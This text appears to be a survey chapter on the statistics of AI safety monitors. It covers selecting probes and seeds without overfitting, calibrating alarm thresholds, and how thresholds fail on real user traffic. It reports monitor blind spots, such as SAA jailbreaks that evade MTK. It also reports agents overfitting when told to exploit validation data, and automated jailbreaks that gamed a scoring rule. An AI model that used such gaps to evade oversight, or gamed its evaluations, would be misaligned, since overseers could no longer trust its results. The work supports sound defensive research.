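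The production system guards a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The system's description does not specify which data was used to choose these weights, but they are so close to equal that the choice of data could have made little difference. The system's main results also come from new data, so tuning α on the older attacks could not have inflated them. The system flagged 0.05% of a month's real traffic, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

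### Which choices matter most

Some choices affect a probe's performance much more than others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes to tell whether a model had been told to be honest or deceptive. The probes used different combinations of four choices: the wording of the two instructions, the facts the model stated, the layer, and the tokens over which the probe averaged. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

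| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the range of options tried. For Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 but wrote dozens of instruction pairs. If they had included poor layers, the choice of layer would have had a larger share.

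The validation data were a weak guide to the most important choice, which was the instruction pair. Natarajan and colleagues had ten evaluation datasets and set aside 50 examples from each of three of them for selection. The pair that did best on these examples raised the average AUROC across the ten datasets from 0.689 with the standard wording to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797.

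Part of the 0.076 difference is luck, because the hindsight choice was made on the same scores used to evaluate it. Another part comes from using a single probe for ten different kinds of deception. The small validation set also limited how well the probe could be chosen. An AUROC of 0.7 measured on 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers has a standard error of about 0.07. Averaging three such datasets reduces it to about 0.04, which is still larger than the 0.032 gain from selection.

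### A hundred seeds per design

The Gemini study is the most detailed published account of these choices in a monitor meant for real use. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and compared several designs. The simplest was a linear probe with mean pooling. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, and other variants take the highest score over single tokens or short windows of tokens.

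Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the validation and test data differ. The short benign prompts were unrelated to programming in the validation set and all about programming in the test set. A threshold or seed that suited only the non-programming prompts would do worse on the test set.

They combined the different errors into a single loss:

loss = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Since the validation data covered only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, the validation loss is (50 · FPR + 5 · FNR)/55, where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of attacks missed. For a probe with a false positive rate of 0.3% that misses 10% of attacks, the loss is about 0.012, with a standard error of about 0.0014. Most of that uncertainty comes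 from the small number of attacks in the validation data, 483.

For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes that differed only in their random seed and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They compared its test loss with that of the probe with the median validation loss, and with the lowest test loss of any probe. The table summarises the results for ten designs.

| Reduction in test loss | Mean | Median | Range |
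|---|---|---|---|
| From the median seed to the chosen seed | 0.008 | 0.003 | −0.003 to 0.031 |
| From the chosen seed to the best seed in hindsight | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.039 |

The mean gain of 0.008 makes seed selection look better than it is. It comes mostly from two designs whose results varied unusually widely between seeds, which gained 0.031 and 0.023. In one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed. Each gain is also noisy because it is a difference between just two probes.

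On average, choosing by validation loss captured a little over a third of the improvement that the best seed in hindsight would have given. Some of the remaining gap arises because the best seed in hindsight was partly lucky. Long benign prompts have one of the two heaviest weights in the loss, and the test set contains only 812 of them, so a few more or fewer false alarms can noticeably change the result. But the validation data covered only two of the nine kinds of error, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

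Kramár and colleagues also estimated how much each design's result depended on the 100 seeds used. The usual bootstrap works poorly here because 63% of resamples include the seed with the lowest validation loss, which is then selected again. They instead drew new pairs of validation and test losses from a smoothed version of the observed ones, picked the lowest validation loss in each draw, and recorded the matching test loss. The resulting intervals include the variation caused by selecting a seed, but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts.

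### Choosing between designs

The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed. The median seed had a test loss of 0.064 for the linear probe with mean pooling and 0.027 for the best design. This difference of 0.037 is more than ten times the median gain from selecting a seed.

However, some of this difference probably comes from unequal tuning. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets with another model, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while attention probes reached 0.975. Other researchers had already reached 0.944 on the same datasets with logistic regression, which is also a linear probe. Kramár and colleagues explain that they had tuned their training settings for much larger probes. Poor training of the linear probe accounted for about four-fifths of the attention probes' apparent advantage on those datasets, and it may also have weakened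 the linear probes in the main comparison.

Kramár and colleagues selected seeds and thresholds by validation loss, but they chose the design for their later experiments after comparing test results. They passed over a variant with a slightly lower test error because its results were less certain. Their best designs performed so similarly that this choice can't have affected the reported error much.

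Kramár and colleagues also changed the loss once during the project. They originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks, so they raised the weight to 5. This affected the ranking. Under the old weights, the plain attention probe had a test error of 0.94%, close to the best design's 0.87%. Under the new weights, it had 3.53%, while the best probe trained on the same short data had 2.50%. They published both sets of results, so readers can check how much the conclusions depend on the weights.

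### When one score suggests the next trial

The 100 seeds form a fixed list, so the earlier calculations for the best of several candidates apply to them. Many searches don't use a fixed list. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI agents that do machine-learning research. The simplest changes its code, measures the validation score, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Each new candidate therefore builds on one that already suits the validation set, partly by luck. These lucky gains can accumulate, which is called adaptive overfitting.

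An example with random guessing shows how much faster a search can overfit when it uses all the earlier scores. Suppose a developer has 300 validation examples and 100 useless monitors, each of which flags examples by tossing a coin. The best of the 100 will be right about 57% of the time on the validation set. Now suppose the developer reverses every monitor that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote. With k monitors and n examples, the majority's expected validation accuracy is about

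Φ( √(2k / (πn)) )

which is 68% here. On new examples, it would still be 50%. The developer needed only one bit of information about each monitor, namely whether it scored above or below 50%. Few developers would do this deliberately, but a search that repeatedly combines its most successful candidates can have a similar effect.

Kramár and colleagues ran an adaptive search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. The system started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. It cut the original probe's test error by about half, according to the measure used in the search.

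Validation error fell sharply at the start of the search. Kramár and colleagues believe this drop came from random variation between seeds, since some seeds happen to suit a given measure better than others. The final design improved less on the test data than the validation curve suggested. To reduce the noise, the researchers scored each design with several seeds. Averaging four independent seeds, for example, halves the noise from the seeds, but it doesn't reduce the error they share from using the same validation examples.

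AlphaEvolve's final design improved on the attention probe it started from but did no better than the designs Kramár and colleagues made by hand. Retrained on the study's full training data, it had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the original attention probe and 2.50% and 2.64% for the researchers' own best designs. In the simulated redraws of seeds, the design they had selected by hand beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time.

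The test of AlphaEvolve's design was not fully independent of the search, because the search's score included errors on some long prompts, which the rest of the study used only for testing. Kramár and colleagues argue that this did not contaminate the results much, because the design also did well with another model and other data. But the original attention probe did equally well in that experiment, so it can't show whether the improvement on long prompts is real.

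Human researchers can adapt to test data in the same way. Kramár and colleagues proposed new pooling rules after finding that attention probes did badly on long prompts. The improvement on long prompts was far too large to be luck, but small differences between the new rules are less trustworthy.

An automated search can also raise a score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks. Some became so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successes. More validation data would not have prevented this, so they changed the scoring rule.

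### Sweeping a cascade on the test data

A cascade uses a probe for easy cases and a detector that needs more compute for uncertain ones. In the Gemini study, the cascade used the probe's classification when the probe's score was below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sent the prompts in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second detector, the cascade had its lowest test error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and this error was lower than either detector's alone.

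Kramár and colleagues varied the thresholds and plotted the results directly on the test data. They argue that this is acceptable because they were sweeping only one parameter. Statistical theory largely supports them. For a single threshold, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that

Pr( any measured rate is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of independent examples. This covers every possible threshold at once, yet the bound is the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for one threshold fixed in advance. Moving a threshold can only add or remove examples in the order of their scores, so the candidates are closely related. A cascade has two thresholds, one for each end of the range of scores, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

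The argument is weaker for the claim that the cascade beats both of its parts. A full sweep includes passing no prompts to the language model, which is the probe alone, and passing all of them, which is the language model alone. The lowest point on the test curve can therefore never be worse than either, and a small advantage would be expected even if combining the detectors had no real benefit. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap.

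A developer also has to choose the thresholds before seeing deployment data. The lowest point on a test curve estimates how well the cascade could do with the best thresholds for the test data. The cascade may do worse with thresholds chosen on validation data.

### Automated searches outside monitoring

Two studies of AI agents show how differently adaptive searches can turn out. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks by running only 32 of them. They asked a coding agent to find the best way to select the tasks and predict the full score. They gave the agent results from six models and scored each method by cross-validation, leaving out one model at a time. They hid a seventh model's results from the agent.

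As the search went through 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

The validation set contained only six models. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so a flexible search can find a method that happens to predict six known scores almost perfectly. The hidden test contained only a seventh model, which was already harder to predict at the start, so the study can't show exactly how much the search inflated the score. Even so, a fall from 2.43 to 0.01 with no benefit elsewhere is strong evidence of overfitting.

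In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found much less overfitting in ordinary agent research. They gave Claude agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents could see a validation score after each attempt but not the validation examples. Validation performance stayed close to performance on held-out data in all eight tasks, over runs of up to several hundred attempts.

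In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. The agents often trained on these examples. They saved a result each time the validation score reached a new high, and in 38 of 102 cases the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

Besides receiving a different instruction, the agents had direct access to the examples, and for several tasks Bertran and colleagues shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. They cut the validation set for CIFAR-10, an image task, from 5,000 examples to 200. The experiment shows that agents can overfit severely under these conditions, but it can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effects of access and sample size. The ordinary runs had at least 5,000 validation examples for every classification task, so they provide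 little evidence that a monitor selected using 300 would avoid overfitting.

Some apparent overfitting comes from inconsistent scoring. Earlier studies found that research agents got worse when they searched for longer. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a decline on 30 Kaggle competitions when agents calculated their own validation scores on changing splits of the data. When the researchers instead scored every candidate on the same hidden examples, performance kept improving for 72 hours. Choosing the final solution with fresh examples, rather than those that had guided the search, then made almost no difference.

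Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, not overfitting, caused the earlier decline. The distinction is partly terminology, since a candidate that wins because of a lucky split also has an inflated score. But the result suggests that developers of monitors would do well to compare all candidates on the same examples, so that their shared sampling error cancels out.

### The description-length bound

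In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues laid the foundations of adaptive data analysis, the theory of reusing data when earlier results influence later choices. Bertran and colleagues use one of its central results to explain why ordinary agents overfit so little. The result bounds overfitting using the number of possible outcomes of a search rather than the number of candidates tried.

Suppose that before looking at the validation data, the developer fixes a set M of possible descriptions. Each description must determine a complete monitor without any further use of the validation data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every monitor in the set satisfies

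|V̂(c) − V(c)| ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

where |M| is the number of descriptions and n the number of validation examples. This is the earlier union bound with |M| in place of the number of candidates. It holds however the developer searches, because it covers every monitor that the search could have produced.

A short description therefore limits overfitting. Specifying one of 100 seeds takes less than seven bits, so the choice of seed can carry little information about individual validation examples. A monitor with thousands of weights fitted to the validation set takes many more bits to describe, so the bound allows far more overfitting.

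Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents' successful strategies could be described briefly. One agent summarised a strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a new agent tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. In the ordinary runs, 38 of 41 attempts came within 5% of the original validation performance. When the original agents had been told to exploit the validation data, the new agents reproduced none of the 38 clearly overfitted results, even with summaries of up to 128 tokens, and failed to reproduce 6 of the 64 other results.

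This is good evidence that the ordinary strategies were simple, but the formal guarantee from a 32-token summary is weak because it has to cover every possible string of tokens, including meaningless ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 300 validation examples, the bound is about ±80 percentage points, too wide to be useful.

### The Ladder and one-bit feedback

A developer can get a stronger guarantee by limiting how much information each trial returns to the search. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder for competition leaderboards in 2015. It updates the best score only when a new entry beats it, and it reports a rounded score. Bertran and colleagues limited the report further, to a single bit.

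Their algorithm requires the developer to set two limits before the search starts: a maximum number of trials, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K. A separate program keeps the validation data and the best score so far. It calculates each new candidate's validation score but returns only "improved" or "not improved". The search ends when it reaches either limit.

The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of replies. Suppose the agent's random seed is fixed. Its next candidate then depends only on the training data and the replies so far, so each sequence of replies leads to one particular monitor. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. By the time of improvement number j, the other j − 1 improvements could have occurred at any of the remaining T − 1 trials, so the number of possible sequences is at most

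Nⱼ = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

Applying the description-length bound, and dividing the allowed error probability δ equally among the K possible improvements, gives the margin

εⱼ = √( ln(2KNⱼ/δ) / (2n) )

With 50 trials, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. All seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence.

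On all eight tasks, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the held-out performance of agents that saw the full score. Bertran and colleagues suggest that most useful changes have effects large enough to detect without an exact score. That may be less true for monitors when the remaining choices are between layers or seeds that perform almost equally well.

### What 300 validation examples allow

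The same formulas give much wider margins for 300 independent examples. The table shows how far a measured accuracy could be from the true accuracy at 95% confidence.

| Search | 300 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, fixed in advance | ±7.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| Best of 100 seeds, fixed in advance | ±11.8 points | ±2.9 points |
| Best of 2,500 designs, fixed in advance | ±13.9 points | ±3.4 points |
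| One-bit feedback, first improvement | ±9.7 points | ±2.4 points |
| One-bit feedback, seventh improvement | ±19.2 points | ±4.7 points |
| Adaptive search that sees 50 exact accuracies | ±69 points | ±21 points |

The last row shows that this argument can't rule out overfitting by as much as 69 points when a search receives 50 exact scores from 300 examples. The ordinary agent runs suggest that the true error is usually far smaller, but the developer has no guarantee of that without fresh test data.

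For accuracies far from 50%, Bertran and colleagues give a tighter formula based on the binomial distribution. If the seventh improvement has a measured accuracy of 90% on 300 examples, this formula puts its true accuracy between about 75% and 98%.

The margins are even wider for the true positive rate, which depends only on the harmful examples. If 100 of the 300 examples are harmful, the simple formula gives ±33 points at the seventh improvement, provided each candidate includes its threshold. The formula does not apply directly to AUROC, which averages over pairs of examples that are not independent. A developer would need about 4,400 validation examples to reduce the margin for accuracy at the seventh improvement to five points.

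## Setting the alarm threshold

Operators usually choose a threshold to meet a false-alarm budget, such as alarms on at most 1% of benign prompts. For that budget, the threshold is the 99th percentile of benign scores. The developer has to estimate this percentile from a calibration set, in which only the few highest scores indicate where the upper tail lies.

### Error from a small calibration set

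Suppose a developer has 200 benign examples and allows two false alarms (1%). The lowest threshold that meets this limit is the third-highest score. If the examples are independent and no scores tie, the true false positive rate at this threshold follows a Beta(3, 198) distribution for any monitor and any score distribution.

To see why, we can replace each score with the share of all benign prompts that score above it. This gives 200 random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the threshold's true false positive rate is the third-smallest. The r-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. Here r = 3 and n = 200, so the mean is 3/201, or 1.5%, and the 95% range is 0.3% to 3.6%. Two developers who follow the same procedure with different samples could get false positive rates that differ tenfold.

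The true rate exceeds a budget α exactly when too few calibration examples come from the top α of benign prompts. If the developer allows a alarms among n examples, the probability of this is

Pr(true rate > α) = Σ (n choose j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, a

If a threshold is set to give two false alarms among 200 calibration examples, there is a 68% chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds the 1% budget. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), the developer sets an acceptable risk δ of exceeding the budget and takes the lowest threshold whose risk is at most δ. The paper's simulations confirm that matching the calibration rate to the budget does not keep the true rate within it.

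The strictest threshold available is the highest benign score, which allows no calibration alarms. Only the j = 0 term remains, so the developer needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 1% budget and 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 benign examples (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). The number is 59 for a 5% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget.

| Benign examples | Alarms allowed | Mean true rate | 95% range | Chance of exceeding 1% |
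|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.03–3.7% | 37% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.1–2.8% | 40% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.3–3.6% | 68% |
| 299 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.01–1.2% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1–1.1% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.3–1.0% | 4% |

With 299 examples, the certified threshold uses only a third of the 1% budget on average, so the monitor misses attacks it could have caught. Increasing the number of examples to 2,000 lets the developer safely use almost two-thirds of the budget.

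The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a much looser bound. For 200 examples, it guarantees that measured false positive rates are within 9.6 percentage points of the true ones, which is of little use for a 1% budget. Certifying 1% this way would take 18,445 benign examples without an alarm. The bound is looser because it covers every threshold at once and doesn't account for the smaller sampling errors of small rates. The calculation with 299 examples requires the developer to fix the number of allowed alarms in advance.

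Gao applied these minimums to monitors for AI agents. One test setting had 23 independent groups of benign tasks, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget, so no finite threshold could qualify. In the setting where the false-positive rate was 18.7% on a 10% budget, the calibration set was large enough. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, which put the true false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, yet the monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases. Gao's estimate of how unlikely this was allows for error in both the threshold and the test, so a small sample is not a plausible explanation.

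### Budgets, accuracy and weighted errors

Some developers instead choose the threshold that maximises accuracy or the F1 score on validation data. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of detected attacks, false alarms and missed attacks. This threshold depends on the harmful examples as well as the benign ones, and on their ratio.

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates the difference with benign scores that follow a standard normal distribution. A budget of 5% of benign examples flagged puts the threshold at 1.65, regardless of how many harmful examples there are. If harmful scores are two units higher on average and harmful examples are twice as common as benign ones, the threshold with the highest accuracy is 0.65, which flags 25.7% of benign examples.

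| Rule | Share of harmful examples | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget | any | 1.65 | 5% | 64% |
| Highest accuracy | 67% | 0.65 | 26% | 91% |
| Highest accuracy | 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| Highest accuracy | 1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |

A developer who maximises accuracy on a balanced validation set will therefore get a monitor that flags 16% of benign traffic. On realistic traffic, where attacks are rare, the most accurate monitor rarely raises an alarm.

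A weighted combination of the two error rates, like the one Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini, does not depend on how many harmful examples the validation set has, but it does depend on which examples they are. If the false positive rate is weighted ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, the best threshold in this example is 2.15, with a false positive rate of 1.6%. If the validation attacks were subtler and scored only one unit above benign prompts on average, the best threshold would be 2.80 and the false positive rate would be 0.3%, so the monitor would interrupt ordinary users less often only because the validation set contained different attacks.

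Developers can also calibrate the threshold on harmful examples alone. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks spread over several messages, uses malicious conversations to limit the share of attacks that succeed. This does not limit false alarms, so a monitor could meet the requirement by stopping every conversation immediately. False alarm rates can vary widely under such a rule. For Llama-3.1-8B, *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful examples' scores, so that 95% of those examples would trigger an alarm. The monitor then flagged 69 of 70 harmless prompts written as close counterparts of harmful ones, but none of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous.

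### What counts as one false alarm

A monitor that checks every message has many chances to raise a false alarm in one conversation. If each of 20 messages has an independent 1% chance of triggering one, 18% of benign conversations will have at least one false alarm. To control the rate per conversation, the developer can set the threshold using the highest score from each benign conversation. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots, using the highest score from each successful attempt at a task. For its own probe, it also tests each candidate threshold against separate limits on false alarms and missed failures, and sets no threshold if none passes.

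The sample size is then the number of conversations or tasks, which may be far smaller than the number of messages. Tied scores can also leave part of the false-alarm budget unused. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calibrated monitors on 3,846 benign records of agents at work, so a 1% budget allowed 38 alarms. One monitor flagged 38 records, but the language model Kimi K3, which rated harmfulness in whole numbers from 0 to 100, flagged only 23, because the next lower threshold can exceed the budget when scores are tied.

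### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a standard way to set a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any score distribution. The developer sorts the n benign calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If a new benign prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 1%, k is 199, so the threshold is the second-highest calibration score.

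*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for each one separately. A developer calibrates once and uses the same threshold for millions of prompts. In the example with 200 prompts, that threshold has a 40% chance of a true rate above 1%, even though the average rate over all possible calibration sets is no more than 1%. The weaker guarantee requires less data. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that a finite threshold exists when α is at least 1/(n + 1), so a 1% error rate requires at least 99 examples instead of 299. One of that paper's calibration sets had 82 examples, too few for a 1% error rate.

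Exchangeability holds if the calibration and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution and the developer fixed the monitor before seeing the calibration prompts. Reusing benign validation data for calibration breaks the second condition. Suppose a developer uses the same 200 benign examples to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate on each of ten equally good monitors, then ships the one that detects the most attacks. That monitor probably detected the most because its threshold happened to be too low. If the ten thresholds have independent errors and the attack set is large, the chosen monitor's true false positive rate averages about 2.3%. Resetting its threshold on fresh benign examples would bring the average back to 1%.

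New kinds of attack can make a monitor miss more attacks, but they don't break a guarantee about false alarms, which concerns only benign prompts. For the same reason, staying within the false-alarm budget is not evidence that a monitor detects attacks well. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) calibrated several detectors on half of XSTest's safe prompts and tested them on the other half. This calibration guaranteed a false positive rate near 5% on average for any score, even a useless one. At that rate, one probe detected 81.1% of unsafe prompts, another 50.7%, and a third method 17.7%.

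### Curated prompts and real users

Exchangeability often fails because developers calibrate on tidy benchmark prompts and then deploy the monitor to real users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the false-alarm budget. The study tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, using four chat models and twelve families of attack. MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 stored benign and malicious prompts at several layers, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations, and the fourth detector is an ordinary linear probe. The study also included a text-based method that flags prompts with improbable wording.

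Each threshold was set to give a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied to 500 benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

| False positive rate on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
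| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable wording | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK raised between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many false alarms as intended. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates were higher. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the intended rate. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

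A further control rules out the small calibration set as the cause. MTK raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when they used the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also transferred better, though still imperfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that some of their benign reference or training prompts also came from Dolly. The calibration prompts didn't duplicate these, but they came from the same source and scored lower than prompts from real users. A developer can easily make the same mistake by holding out part of the benign training data for calibration.

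### Detection within the real budget

The low thresholds had also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. After Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, false positive rates were close to the budget, but the detectors caught far fewer attacks. The figures for the linear probe are averages over the twelve attack families.

| Model | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget set on Dolly | Detected, 5% budget set on ToxicChat | Detected, 1% budget set on ToxicChat |
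|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% on Llama-3 was the best result of any internal detector at a 1% budget. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962 on the same model, but detected only 17.4% of attacks at that budget.

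Averages hide families that a detector misses almost completely. Even at a 5% budget, in 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one family of 50 or more prompts, despite ranking that family well (an AUROC of at least 0.85). The clearest case is SAA, an attack that places a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught 0.2% of the prompts. The original SAA prompts all shared one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 versions with different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these versions with the added string and 96.9% without it.

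A small error in the threshold can decide whether a monitor catches a family of attacks with tightly bunched scores. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the attack's scores were bunched just below the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, the true rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 200 benign calibration prompts and 0.7 with 1,000. With 200, the developer could report catching nearly all SAA prompts or very few, depending on which benign prompts were in the set.

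### The released seeds

MTK's published code specifies a random seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these with about 50 seeds per model and found that the specified seed had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second-highest on the fourth. Seeds picked without regard to their results would rank that high on all four models about one time in three million. Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer how the seeds were chosen.

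Choosing a seed by its results would be especially misleading here because the seed determines both the detector's reference prompts and the attack prompts used to test it, so a good score may partly reflect easy test prompts. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the released seed, but the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, SAA detection still ranged from 0% to 100%.

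They also changed the reference prompts deliberately, replacing 200 malicious ones with prompts that resembled SAA and recalibrating the threshold. SAA detection on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who changes the reference prompts to catch one attack family therefore needs to recheck every family at the new threshold.

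### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

A fixed threshold can fail on new data even when the monitor still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separately measures three properties of a monitor that reads a model's attention: how well it ranks prompts (AUROC), whether it is calibrated (a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of harm), and how well a threshold set on the original data works on new data.

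AUROC fell from 0.985 on the original test data to 0.850 on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, and F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Changing only the threshold, using labels for a fifth of the new data, raised F1 to 0.664. Translating the prompts into another language and back into English lowered neither AUROC nor F1.

The two drops on WildJailbreak are not directly comparable, because F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. When Luo and colleagues reweighted both datasets so that harmful and benign prompts counted equally, the original threshold had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, almost the same as the best possible 0.796. The different class proportions therefore account for much of this monitor's apparent threshold failure. Two other internal detectors still had larger gaps between the two scores after the same reweighting.

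A threshold set from benign scores avoids the dependence on class proportions, but it can still fail if the benign prompts change. Luo and colleagues describe the possible error as the sum of two terms:

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + maxₜ |F_new(t) − F_cal(t)|

The first term is the DKW sampling error. The second is the largest difference, across all thresholds t, between the share of new benign prompts that score at or below t and the share of calibration benign prompts that do. More calibration data reduces only the first term.

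On data like the calibration set, a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms produced 5.7%. On WildJailbreak, the threshold set on benign data alone caught 3% of harmful prompts, while one set using the new data would have caught 25%. In another test, the thresholds set to allow 0.1% and 1% false alarms were above every score in the new dataset, so the filter blocked nothing. This failure is the opposite of what happened with MTK, and operators are less likely to notice it.

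### From no alerts to 69

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a filter that looks for malicious instructions spreading between AI agents. The filter measures how much an agent's email repeats the text the agent received. It doesn't read activations, but its threshold can fail on new data just as an activation monitor's can. Xiao set the threshold using 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, allowing at most three alerts per model. These replies triggered no alerts. On 192 new replies from each model, with different request templates and source formats, the filter raised 15 alerts for one model (7.8%) and 69 for the other (35.9%).

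If the 192 calibration replies were independent, zero alerts would put the true alert rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template tend to trigger alerts together, the effective sample size is closer to 24, and the upper limit is 11.7%. Having too few templates could therefore explain the 15 alerts, but probably not the 69. Xiao changed the templates and the source formats together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In an earlier version, calibration and test replies shared templates and the calibrated threshold produced no test alerts, so a random split of those replies would have hidden the problem.

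The higher threshold also eliminated most of the detection. Of the 19 messages that successfully spread the instruction, the filter caught 11 at its default threshold of 0.5 and only one at the calibrated threshold.

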